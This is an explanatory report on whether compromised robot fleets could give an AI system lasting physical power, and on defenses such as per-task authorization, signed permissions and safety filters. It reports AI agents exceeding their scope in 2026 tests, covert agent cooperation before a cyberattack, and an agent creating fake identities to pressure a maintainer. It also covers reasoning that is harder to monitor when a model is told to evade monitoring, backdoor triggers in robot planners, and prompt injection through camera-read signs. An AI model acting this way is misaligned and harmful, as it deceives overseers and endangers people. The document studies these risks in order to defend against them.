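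Vermeer and colleagues sort the possible harm into four levels: intimidation, violence, considerable damage and catastrophic damage. They apply these levels to individuals, organized groups and hostile states, and list no catastrophic damage for individuals acting alone. In the text, they say that states or a misaligned AI might cause catastrophic damage.

The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. It also counts self-driving cars and drones as robots, and its examples of the worst harm depend heavily on them. A robot vacuum or shelf carrier can do much less. The paper acknowledges that a hacked Roomba is far less dangerous than a hacked humanoid, and that the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings. For home and warehouse fleets, it therefore supports a narrower warning about a future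 in which robots with capable hands are as common as vacuums are now.

They also reason that a robot is probably less useful to an AI-enabled attacker if it can't run a large model itself. This needs updating because, since they wrote the paper, general models in the cloud have learned to operate arms and simulated humanoids, so a robot with a modest computer can use a large model over a network. It loses most of its intelligence when the connection breaks, so onboard computing still affects how easily people could regain control.

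### What the International AI Safety Report covers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts published in February 2026, defines loss of control strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity.

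The review lists three relevant features of the setting: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system has access to, and what it has permission to do. A robot fleet would be a form of access, and its importance would depend partly on where the robots work, since a hospital relies on its delivery robots more than a household relies on its robot vacuum.

However, the section on loss of control doesn't mention robots. Its examples of access are internet connections, cloud computing and software tools. The chapter on capabilities lists useful robotic work, such as housework, among the things general-purpose AI cannot do. Models have since learned some simple tasks that involve handling objects, but they are still poor at housework.

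An AI system could meet the review's definition without moving a physical object, for example by copying itself across data centers faster than people could remove it. Loss of control therefore does not require robots, although they could worsen its consequences or make recovery harder.

### Could an AI system use people instead?

People already do almost everything that a robot can, and an AI system might persuade or pay them to act for it. Vermeer treats human help as a requirement in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an opinion article about a separate RAND study. He and two colleagues asked what an AI system would need in order to cause human extinction. They concluded that it would need:

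- extinction as an objective;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people to support it.

The team found that an AI system lacking any of these would fail, and that even one with all of them would face an immensely difficult task. Extinction is a far more extreme outcome than most losses of control, but the list is still useful here because it requires the AI system to get people's help at first and later to manage without them. Hired helpers could meet only the first requirement, whereas sufficiently capable robots might meet both.

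For most physical jobs today, a person would be much more useful than a robot. People can drive, open doors, improvise when something goes wrong and work for hours without a model guiding each movement. It is less clear whether an AI agent could reliably recruit people. The small number of completed jobs on RentAHuman is weak evidence of demand, and there is no public record of an agent organizing a large workforce.

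The main reason robot fleets could add something is that human helpers can refuse. People may ask what a job is for, tell a friend or call the police, and each additional helper is another possible witness. A fleet with poor authorization accepts any valid command, even thousands at once in the middle of the night. Human helpers would probably become harder to find if the public knew that an AI system was out of control. But owners would then have a strong reason to switch their robots off, so robots wouldn't necessarily be more dependable.

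Robots have a clear advantage over hired people in observation. A vacuum maker's cloud may already reach hundreds of thousands of living rooms, and no employer could place helpers in that many. For work that requires hands, the objection is sound for now, but it will weaken if robots learn to do most of what a hired person can.

### Power, repairs and the people who provide them

Robots and the computers that control them also need electricity, spare parts and repairs. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that current AI systems are nowhere near self-sufficient because they depend on a power grid that people operate, so an AI system that killed everyone would probably destroy itself too.

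Much smaller plans would also depend on people to keep the robots running. Robot vacuums and warehouse carriers can charge themselves, but someone has to pull the hair out of a vacuum's brush, and technicians replace the carriers' worn wheels and batteries. A humanoid usually runs for a few hours at most on a charge, and few owners have one that can repair another robot.

In a response to Vermeer's article, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, argues that once people had lost control of an AI system, it could wait as long as necessary for the means to carry out its plans. On this view, the limits of today's robots would only delay the system.

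That reply depends on the system surviving the wait, which is dangerous if people can still find and unplug its computers. The *International AI Safety Report* found that models couldn't reliably complete key steps needed to copy themselves onto new computers, such as passing identity checks to obtain cloud services. A patient AI system would first need to become hard to remove. It might use capable robots to do that, but the argument about patience doesn't show that those robots will exist in time.

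### Five conditions for three kinds of fleet

A fleet would give an AI system lasting physical power only if the system had access to the robots, the skill to use them, enough robots for the purpose, enough time and some way to stop people from shutting them down. The table summarizes the evidence for each kind of fleet.

| Condition | Robot vacuums | Warehouse carriers | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
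| Access | Researchers found cloud flaws that exposed thousands of vacuums at one maker and probably hundreds of thousands at another | Researchers found flaws in several products, mostly reachable from a site's own network | Researchers found a cloud flaw that reached any connected Unitree G1, and other flaws that worked nearby |
| Competence | Reliable at cleaning floors; nearly all lack hands | Reliable at carrying loads across a mapped floor; most can't grasp single items | Some success at simple tasks, mostly in simulation; poor at housework |
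| Number | Tens of millions | More than a million at Amazon alone, spread over more than 300 sites | Tens of thousands, mainly in entertainment, research and data collection |
| Duration | One cleaning run at a time, then back to the charger | Long shifts with automatic charging and human maintenance | A few hours per charge; often with a person operating or helping |
| Resistance to shutdown | Almost none, but the owner may not notice a problem | Little, because trained staff are nearby | Little, though somebody may have to approach a moving machine |

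No type of fleet meets all five conditions. Vacuums come closest on access and number, but they have no hands, and a better AI model wouldn't change that. Carriers are strong and dependable in buildings designed for them, but staff there can stop them. Humanoids have more useful bodies, but there are few of them and they still need a great deal of help.

The best result in each column comes from a different type of robot. Vacuums are the most numerous, carriers are the strongest and humanoids have hands, so combining these results would overstate what an AI system could do. Robots of different types can work together in a planned system, but only with suitable places, tasks and software. Vermeer and colleagues compare the total number of robots with the size of the US federal workforce, which shows how widespread robots are, but a federal employee can do far more than a robot vacuum.

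The kind of access also differs from case to case. Researchers demonstrated most of the flaws on their own machines, and makers have fixed some of the flaws. The findings show that large-scale access has been possible, but they don't show that an AI system could get it today.

Grid Robotics' November 2026 research roadmap, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, ranks robot work by how much responsibility people can hand over, from a single movement to a complete task, a workflow, and finally a standing role such as looking after a household. It places home robots at the level of complete tasks, with remote operators covering much of the rest. Robot vacuums are reliable because their job is fixed, so their reliability is little evidence that a robot could run a household.

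Models also find objects much more often than they complete tasks with them. On HumanCLAW, one of the benchmarks the roadmap reviews, the best model located the target in 64.9% of attempts but completed the task in only 16.8%. The robot in that test could already walk, turn and climb stairs. It failed because it lost track of its own body.

Robots' ability to work unattended for long periods is even less well established. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a survey published in November 2026, found no evidence of sustained, unattended operation across a broad and properly tested range of tasks. Warehouse carrier robots work for long periods, but they do a narrow set of jobs and people maintain them.

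The cost of continuous control limits the number of humanoids that an AI system could use at once. On RoboQuest, another simulated benchmark in the roadmap, an average attempt by GPT-6 Astra covered 10.4 minutes of simulated time but took 53.8 minutes of real time and cost $11.29. At that rate, using a model to control 1,000 robots for an hour would cost about $12,600. An AI system that avoided paying would still need the computing power, which people could cut off at the data center.

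A large number of robots could cause the most trouble when people try to shut them down. In an Effective Altruism Forum post announcing a new safety laboratory, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson warn that stopping or reconfiguring a fleet may require people to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes, which would slow any response. Permanent network connections make central control easier but create security and privacy risks.

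Vacuum owners are usually near their machines and can pick them up or switch them off. It is harder to tell owners that they need to do this, especially if the compromised cloud service also sends the maker's app notifications. A warehouse operator has fewer people to inform and can use its emergency stops. Humanoids would be harder to handle safely, but they would stop when their batteries ran out, unless they could recharge.

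For today's fleets, the computers running the AI model are usually a better target for emergency action than the robots. If only the robots were stopped, the AI system might continue to run in a data center and use other tools, whereas stopping the AI system would leave a cloud-controlled robot with only its onboard software.

### Do AI agents exceed their limits?

Several AI agents exceeded their permitted limits in 2026, including on the open internet. None of the incidents below involved robots, but they matter here because a robot fleet's weak security would be dangerous mainly if AI agents exceeded their instructions or were given harmful ones.

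In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and working together before the attack. This matters for fleets because controlling many complex robots might require many copies of a model to coordinate. But coordinating robots in a physical space is much harder than sharing information in software.

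The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned behavior in its tests from July 25 to 28. It had given agents a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and with the filters against cyber misuse switched off, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*. The institute reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*.

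About 8% of the runs included at least one such action, but five of the seven models took none, so the combined rate is not a good estimate for any one model. The permissive settings also make the test a poor guide to how often customers would see this behavior. It still shows that agents can move from a test task to real targets without anyone asking them to.

One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The agent was trying to get a person to do something it couldn't do alone, so the incident is relevant to the argument that AI systems could use people in place of robots. According to the AI Security Institute's technical paper, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), all the attempts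 failed and there was no known real-world harm.

Anthropic investigated four other incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Some of its behavior may therefore have come from a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation. Anthropic searched its records for similar cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found no others that were as severe or worse.

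A mistaken belief about internet access is less likely to explain the UK results, because the institute deliberately gave its agents that access. The institute described the agents' actions as unsanctioned and aimed at real people and organizations, according to Constellation Research. Anthropic said it also planned to assess the Mythos 5 transcripts from those tests.

Newer models may be much better at staying within limits. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives agents a difficult or impossible task and measures whether they go beyond their authorized target. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases without production safeguards, while Astra did so in 0%.

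This is a large improvement, but a zero in a test can't prove that the true rate is zero. If a model made no violations in 100 independent attempts, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. In another OpenAI test, which used computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior, Astra caused unwanted outcomes at a rate of 2.4%, compared with 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests where it was explicitly asked to evade monitoring.

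A model that stays within its limits can still be unsafe if its user gives it a harmful task. In Robocurve's robot tests, Astra usually attempted the dangerous acts that a person requested. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that in RoboHarm, a test with a real robot, six leading models refused 72% of harmful requests in text but only 18% when they controlled the robot. A low rate of unauthorized behavior in software therefore can't replace a safety test on a robot.

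The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established, concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* that the Hugging Face incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it warns that stopping this incident doesn't show that people can reliably control more capable agents.

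*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible and recommends continued monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes growing evidence of relevant capabilities but considers them insufficient for loss of control. It cites the *International AI Safety Report* for that judgment, so the Consensus and the Report shouldn't count as independent assessments.

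Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of loss of control. The UN panel's definition covers situations where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. People stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the incident fits the UN panel's definition better than the report's stricter one.

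### What an AI system could do with today's fleets

The evidence is strongest for sensing. DJI's flaw gave one customer access to cameras and microphones in strangers' homes, and a vacuum can carry its camera from room to room. Perlo and colleagues point out that this mobility lets robots collect information that a fixed camera or microphone would miss. They worry that people in governments or companies could use such data as leverage over individuals. An AI system with the same information could presumably do the same, so robots might first help it influence people, without doing any physical work.

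Humanoids could also be useful sensors, especially in offices or homes, but there are too few for broad surveillance. A warehouse carrier may have only a laser scanner or a camera pointed at the floor, and it stays inside one business. Even among vacuums, many models have no camera.

All three kinds of fleet could plausibly cause a nuisance. The people who took over Ecovacs vacuums in 2024 frightened several households, which fits RAND's category of intimidation on a small scale. Carriers could do more economic damage, because a warehouse that depends on them can't ship goods when they stop. In a hospital, a late delivery of medicine could affect patients, though a person could usually deliver it by hand. Humanoids are so rare in ordinary workplaces that losing them would seldom disrupt much.

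Robots could also injure people, but published evidence doesn't support the idea of a coordinated fleet doing so on a large scale. A robot vacuum can do little more than trip someone, but a loaded carrier robot or a falling humanoid could cause serious injury. The humanoid is more likely than the carrier to lack a separate, proven safety system.

A robot needs less skill to injure someone than to do useful work. In RT-Safe, a simulated test in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, collisions on difficult routes rose 12.3-fold when the surroundings kept moving while the model was computing, though the models completed about as many tasks. Only 0.7% of runs were both successful and safe, compared with 19.8% when the simulation paused. A robot could therefore become more dangerous before it became more capable, even if its controller didn't intend to hurt anyone. Perlo and colleagues cite several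 reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots, which suggests that accidents deserve attention as well as takeovers.

None of these fleets could give an AI system lasting independence from people. That would require robots to keep power stations and data centers running, transport supplies, replace worn parts and repair each other. Vacuums and carriers don't have the bodies for this work. Some humanoids may be physically capable of parts of it, but they can't yet do it reliably or for long enough. RAND's most severe levels of harm don't all require independence, but today these robots would add little to an AI system's ability to cause harm that severe.

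### Could robots build more robots?

A fleet that could maintain and reproduce itself would answer many of the objections above. Alt and colleagues describe robots that could build and maintain other robots, including copies of themselves. The resulting economy could grow very quickly, in what they call an "industrial explosion". They consider physical self-replication a possible route to loss of control and acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to steer such growth toward human needs.

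If a group of robots could build an equally large group in one year, and the new robots could do the same, their number would double every year. In ten years, 1,000 robots would become about a million. If each doubling took three months, this would take two and a half years, provided that energy, materials and factory space didn't run out.

Even a small amount of remaining human work would greatly limit this growth. If robots did 90% of the work of building a robot and people did the other 10%, the same human workforce could build at most ten times as many robots as it could alone. If people did 1%, the limit would be a hundred times as many. Once output reached the limit, it would stop growing unless more people joined or robots took over more of the work. An industrial explosion would therefore depend on whether robots could do the tasks that are hardest to automate.

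Robot arms already weld and assemble many products, including parts of other robots. A self-sustaining robot industry would also need to produce chips, motors and batteries, mine the materials for them and repair all the equipment. Today's humanoid robots are still learning household tasks such as loading a dishwasher. Rapid progress could change this, but even an impressive demonstration of one assembly task would be weak evidence that robots could handle every step from mining to repair.

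Alt and colleagues raise the possibility that a robot with access to its own hardware might remove its safeguards. This could weaken even the physical protections that limit robots now, such as separate safety controllers. The robot would need access to the right parts and much better handling skills than current humanoids have. Still, this possibility is one reason to check whether a robot could physically reach a safety device, as well as whether an intruder could reprogram it.

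Gradual dependence on robots seems much closer to current experience. Once machines do most of the work in a building, its owners redesign it to suit the machines, as the owners of many warehouses and ports already have. Workers also lose the practical knowledge needed to take over again. Alt and colleagues compare this with how planners rebuilt cities around cars and now struggle to change them.

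Dependence on robots could make a shutdown costly even if no robot resisted it. A company may have the legal authority and technical ability to stop its warehouse robots but be unable to serve customers without them. If the alternative were closing for weeks, it might keep running a system it didn't fully trust. This is closer to what the *International AI Safety Report* calls passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so broadly that their own control weakens. A misaligned AI system could benefit from that dependence even if it did nothing to create it.

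Alt and colleagues also expect physical AI to concentrate economic power, since few companies can afford the factories, supply chains and service networks that large robot fleets require. This concern is mainly about people controlling robots, but it could also affect an emergency, because the decision to stop much of a country's physical work might rest with a few companies that would lose money by stopping it.

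In response, Alt and colleagues propose a research program on "physical AI", meaning AI that acts directly through machines. The new laboratory, Convergent Robotics, plans to test leading models in realistic scenarios on real robots, because they may recognize a simulation as a test and behave differently. Alt and colleagues argue that existing safety methods rely too heavily on language. A robot also receives images and touch and movement data, and its output may be a motor command, so a monitor that checks only words could miss the dangerous part.

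*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* supports that concern with a study in which a language model checked robot behavior for safety. The model missed nearly 83% of the unsafe sequences, either by calling them safe or by identifying the wrong step. The study doesn't show what would work in the model's place, and Alt and colleagues say researchers in the field are still unsure which questions to ask. They are also recruiting collaborators for their laboratory, which gives them an interest in persuading others that the field needs more attention.

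The possibility of self-replicating robots makes human involvement worth measuring, because independence is the condition that current fleets are furthest from meeting. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends that companies report how many times people intervene per task, or per shift for robots that work continuously. If companies also counted charging, cleaning and repairs, a sustained fall in the total toward zero would be an early sign that a fleet was coming to depend less on people. The possibility of self-replication doesn't by itself justify treating every robot vacuum as a major threat, and the October review of loss-of-control evidence points out that regulators have to divide limited resources among many risks.

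## What can per-task authorization and other technical controls prevent?

Per-task authorization could stop an intruder or a misled AI agent from making a robot do anything outside a task its owner had approved. It couldn't stop a harmful task that the owner approved, or one that an intruder approved with a stolen key. A simpler remedy for the fleet-wide failures of 2026 was for the makers' servers to check who owned which robot.

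### From a request to an expired permission

Per-task authorization permits one stated task on one robot, within set limits, and then expires. Ordinary account access is much broader. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a bank that can only ask whether an agent may make transfers in general, even when the user wants one particular transfer. Linking an assistant to a robot's account creates the same problem, because the assistant can usually start any task the account allows, at any time.

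*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the idea behind per-task authorization to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists who argued in 1975 that a program should have only the access its job requires. Companies settled for granting access by job role because nobody could rewrite an employee's permissions before every task. But an AI agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so software can set the agent's permissions when it assigns the task.

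*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that each permission specify the resource, the allowed operation, its limits, an expiry time, any approval it needs, and whether the agent may pass the permission on. *CAPMAS* (2026) describes a system for groups of agents in which an agent can pass on narrower permissions but never broader ones.

Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, apply the idea to robots whose plans come from a language model. Their process has five steps:

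1. A person or agent requests a task. Software turns the request into a structured form and asks about anything unclear, such as which package or which office.
2. The owner approves the structured version. Riskier actions can require two or more approvers.
3. The owner's private key signs the permission. Anyone who changes it afterward makes the signature invalid, and a one-time number prevents reuse.
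4. Before each action, a small program called a gate compares the action with the permission. A separate check decides whether the action is physically safe, and the robot moves only if both checks succeed.
5. The permission expires, and the gate logs each decision. Every log entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry changes all the later fingerprints.

The gate also tracks where information came from. If a robot's camera captures a sign with a new delivery address, the language model may accept it as valid, but only a newly signed permission can change the destination. This addresses prompt injection without requiring the model to reject every such sign.

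Chepuri and Srivastava tested this in 240 trials that used text from untrusted sources to try to change a robot's task. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the false instructions in about a fifth of its trials, and the open model Qwen2.5 7B followed them in 72% of its trials. The two models proposed a total of 109 unauthorized actions, and the gate rejected all of them. In a smaller test with eleven unauthorized actions, a physical safety check alone let all eleven through because none was dangerous. Adding the gate blocked them and still allowed all seven legitimate actions.

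The perfect score is limited evidence of the gate's effectiveness, because the gate follows fixed rules and the unauthorized actions broke those rules. The experiment also didn't include a real or simulated robot. A mistake in an early version was more informative. It allowed a robot to return to base when it shouldn't have, because nobody had written the low-battery condition into the permission.

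A permission can also become outdated while a robot is working. Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, studied this with a simulated 30-ton excavator. Their system ties a one-use permission to an exact movement, checks it again just before the movement starts, and keeps checking every 10 milliseconds. It let no unauthorized movement start in 552 attack cases and accepted all 120 legitimate cases. A comparison system that made its full check only at approval let 120 unauthorized movements start.

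Continuous checks also made a clear difference when the simulated operator closed a dumping site after the excavator had started moving. A system that checked only at the start dumped up to 1.23 cubic meters of soil there. With continuous checks, the excavator dumped nothing if the site closed before unloading began, and at most 0.33 cubic meters if unloading had already begun. A household robot would also need continuous checks during any task long enough for its owner to change their mind.

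None of this work describes a consumer robot that uses per-task authorization. Some robots have related features, such as Spot's lease, which lets only one program control it at a time, and NEO's off-limits rooms, but these don't limit the robot to one stated task.

### Carrying a parcel to the kitchen

Suppose a courier leaves a parcel just inside the front door, and an AI agent asks a household robot with arms to take it to the kitchen. The owner's permission might include the following details.

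| Part of the permission | Value | What the robot would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | This robot's serial number | Use of the permission on another robot |
| Task | Pick up, carry and put down | Opening the parcel |
| Object | One parcel by the front door, up to 5 kilograms | Picking up the keys beside it |
| Place | Hallway and kitchen | Entering a bedroom |
| Time | Ten minutes, once | A second trip, or a trip that night |
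| Speed and force | 0.5 meters per second and 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kilograms | Moving faster or pushing harder |
| Camera | Navigation only | Recording or sending video |
| Signature | Key on the owner's phone | A permission signed with any other key |

The owner sees a short version of the permission on their phone and approves it. The robot verifies the signature, then checks each action against the permission. The permission ends when the parcel is on the kitchen counter, even if several minutes remain.

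Per-task authorization adds almost no protection against a stolen password if that password is enough to approve tasks, because the thief can approve their own requests. The people who drove Ecovacs vacuums around in 2024 had apparently logged in with owners' passwords. Approval therefore needs to require something besides a password, such as a key stored in the phone's security chip or a button press on the robot. A thief with only the password could then submit requests but would have to wait for the owner to approve one.

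Per-task permission is most useful if the maker's cloud lets one device send commands to others, as Shark's did. A stranger's command might reach the robot, but the robot wouldn't move without a permission that names it and carries the owner's signature. This would protect the robot even before the maker fixed its server.

Per-task authorization would do much less for privacy. Someone can read a robot's messages without the robot accepting a command, so requiring permission for movement wouldn't have kept DJI customers' floor plans private. The gate that checks permissions also has to cover every command, because a command that can run any code, like Shark's, could switch off a gate on the same computer. Chepuri and Srivastava assume that nobody can bypass the gate or tamper with it.

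The worst case is a compromise of the service that signs permissions. If one company service signs for every robot, an intruder who controls it can issue valid permissions for the whole fleet. Each permission would have the right serial number and a genuine signature, so the robot would act on it. The security proofs for AuthGuard-R explicitly exclude stolen keys.

Some protection would remain if the robot had limits that no permission could raise, such as a maximum speed set in a separate controller. The robot could also require signatures from several keys stored in different places, for example any two of three, so that stealing one wouldn't be enough. In the parcel example, the key is on the owner's phone, so a thief who stole the key could command only that household's robot.

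### Why a permission can't judge a task's purpose

The robot would carry the parcel to the kitchen even if the parcel belonged to a neighbor. The gate checks the object, rooms and limits, but it cannot check why someone wants the parcel moved. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that an authorized person can sign a harmful task and that the gate will enforce it as signed.

Honest owners can also approve more than they intended. *CAPMAS* notes that its tokens, the signed records of what an agent may do, can't determine which permissions a plain-language request needs. A person or a program has to turn "bring the parcel in" into a list of rooms and actions. If an AI model writes the list and adds a room by mistake, the owner may approve the list without noticing the error.

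The gate also depends on the robot's information about its surroundings. If the robot's software places it in the kitchen when it is in the bedroom, a working gate will approve actions in the wrong room.

An AI agent outside human control could pass every check by getting owners to approve ordinary-looking tasks. But it would need a separate approval for each task, and each approval would leave a record. This would make it hard for the agent to command robots in thousands of homes without anyone noticing, as long as people give the approvals and the signing keys are secure.

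### Hidden triggers and a checker for harmful plans

A plan checker tries to judge whether a task would cause harm, which a permission can't do. In October 2026, researchers at Binghamton University described a new danger in robot planning and a possible defense (Patel, 2026, *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*).

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone puts into an AI model during training. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, built one for models that plan robots' tasks. The model plans normally until a trigger word appears in a request, then produces a harmful plan. The researchers left the main language model unchanged and hid the backdoor in a small set of extra parameters, of the kind robot developers can use to adapt a general model to a particular job.

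In tests of seven open models with two triggers each, the triggers produced the harmful plan between 97.3% and 100% of the time. Without a trigger, the models gave the right kind of plan at least 99.4% of the time, so a company that tested only ordinary requests would probably miss the backdoor. In a laboratory demonstration, a robot arm that should have served an apple made a cutting motion on a toy hand instead.

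For this attack to work, an attacker has to supply the model's training data or interfere with its training, and a request to the robot then has to contain the trigger. But one of the researchers, Adnan Siraj Rakin, told Patel that many robotics companies use models trained by others, which makes the scenario practical.

Per-task authorization might stop a robot from cutting the wrong object. If the robot had permission to cut only an apple, the authorization check would reject a plan to cut anything else. This would work only if the robot correctly identified what was under the knife.

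*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that uses another language model as a safety judge. Software first filters out objects unrelated to the plan. The judge then checks one action at a time and keeps a record of what has changed. This record could help it detect, for example, that a robot is throwing away a box in which it earlier put somebody's medicine.

The researchers tested PROTEA using 750 harmless household plans and 91 harmful behaviors they wrote themselves, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. They inserted these behaviors into household plans and compared step-by-step judging with a simpler method, in which the model read the whole plan at once. The table shows results for three of the six models. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

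| Judge | Whole plan: recall | Whole plan: precision | Step by step: recall | Step by step: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

These three models did worse overall when they judged plans step by step. They caught about as many harmful plans but raised many more false alarms, sometimes just because a robot approached a trash can. The other three models had more room to improve. When they read the whole plan at once, Llama 3.3 caught 78.7% of harmful plans, Mixtral 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%. All three did better when they judged each step.

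False alarms would be a much bigger problem in a real home, where almost every plan is harmless. If one plan in 10,000 were harmful, a judge that caught 95% of harmful plans but wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones would raise more than 500 false alarms for every harmful plan it caught, and most owners would switch it off.

The models in this test are also old, and newer ones may do better. But Altaweel and colleagues tested PROTEA on plans with harmful steps they had inserted, not on the output of a model with a MuTRAP backdoor, so the results don't show how well it would catch that attack. The language model in the study that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites also missed most unsafe sequences. A plan checker is therefore useful as an extra warning, but it is a weak reason to give a robot more freedom.

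### Controls in the network and the cloud

Broker permissions that limit each robot and account to its own channels would most directly address the failures at DJI and Shark. They would protect privacy as well as control over the robots' movement, but they wouldn't stop someone with the owner's login or an administrator's account.

Signatures on individual messages also help the rightful operator stay in control. In the home system that Zhan and colleagues studied, one agent stopped trusting the whole channel after receiving obviously forged messages, and refused the operator's real commands too. A person had to restore trust through a separate messaging app. With signed messages, the agent could have rejected the forgeries and kept obeying its operator.

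SROS2 does a similar job inside robots that run ROS 2, the newer version of the free robot software that the MiR carriers used. These robots' programs exchange messages over a network, and without added security, another program on it may be able to join in. SROS2 gives programs their own certificates, encrypts their messages and enforces signed rules about which channels each may use. That would address the kind of open channel that let outsiders command MiR's carriers.

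SROS2 doesn't check whether a command makes sense. If the planning program has permission to send movement commands, SROS2 gives harmful and useful ones the same protection. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore propose using it alongside their gate. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of 89 studies related to humanoid security, also identifies ROS 2 communication as a weak point. Its security scores for three humanoids, Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit, ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%.

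Signed updates keep an intruder on the update server from installing new software, but robots should also reject older versions. Otherwise, the intruder could reinstall one that has a genuine signature and a known flaw. Releasing updates in stages limits the damage from a bad version with a valid signature. If a maker with a million robots starts with 1%, the version reaches 10,000 robots before the next stage. This helps only if someone monitors those robots and an intruder can't skip the wait between stages.

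Limits on fleet-wide commands cover a gap in per-task authorization, because a robot checking its own permission can't detect that thousands of others have received the same order. A maker could require a second employee to approve any order that would move more than, say, 100 robots within a minute. This might catch a mass order like the one in the Yandex Taxi attack, where each trip looked normal on its own. The limit should run on a separate system so that an intruder who can issue orders can't also remove the limit. Stop commands should be exempt because they may be urgent.

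If a robot operates only locally, no one can reach it through the maker's cloud. The owner may lose remote access and automatic updates, and an intruder on the home network could still send forged messages like those that Zhan and colleagues' broker accepted.

### Limits on the robot's movements

A speed limit reduces the harm from a collision even if every check on the command has failed. A robot's kinetic energy is half its mass times its speed squared, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. A 35-kilogram robot has about 4.4 joules of kinetic energy at 0.5 meters per second, compared with 70 joules at 2 meters per second.

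A speed limit does little to reduce the energy of a humanoid's fall. If the robot's center of mass drops by 0.6 meters, the fall releases about 206 joules, 47 times the energy it had while walking slowly. For wheeled carriers and fixed arms, however, speed and force limits on a separate controller are strong protection, provided that the controller doesn't keep its factory password, as MiR's did.

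A geofence is a boundary on a robot's map that the robot may not cross. It can keep a robot out of a bedroom, but only if the robot tracks its own position correctly, and the robot's camera can still see into the room through an open door. The boundary should also be stored where someone with only the app's password can't change it.

Humanoids can have a safety filter, which is software that changes each movement command as little as possible while keeping the robot's body away from obstacles. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven such filters in October and found that each one failed in some cases, both in simulation and on a real Unitree G1.

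The weakness comes from a setting that controls how quickly the robot must move away from danger. If the setting is too low, the robot's momentum can carry an arm into an obstacle before the filter turns it around. If it is too high, the filter may require a movement that the joints can't make. The right value depends on the robot's posture, its task and the objects around it.

Bao and colleagues showed that adding an ordinary task could leave a robot in a position from which its safety filter couldn't prevent a collision during the next task, even though each task was safe by itself. But the researchers knew the filter's settings and the obstacle's position, and on the real robot they tested only upper-body movements near one stationary obstacle. They don't know how common such situations are, so the result doesn't show that safety filters usually fail.

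Per-task authorization might not prevent this, because the owner might approve both tasks. But a permission could block new tasks until the current one is finished. Bao and colleagues suggest a similar rule and accept that it would make the robot less flexible.

A physical stop button bypasses the network and the AI model, but it isn't equally safe on every robot. Cutting the power is fine for a vacuum, but a humanoid may fall, and Bao and colleagues warn that even switching to a fixed recovery pose can cause a fall or a collision. The excavator simulation also shows that the stopping method matters. When the control system froze its target position, the upper body swung back by 24.9 degrees and took 6.3 seconds to settle. A planned stop reduced the swing to 0.05 degrees and took 2.1 seconds.

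A robot can also be too easy to stop. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) found that a few words that sound like a safety warning can halt a robot controlled by a language model. Stopping unnecessarily is usually better than failing to stop when necessary, but it could matter if the robot is delivering medicine.

### Approvals, delays and keys

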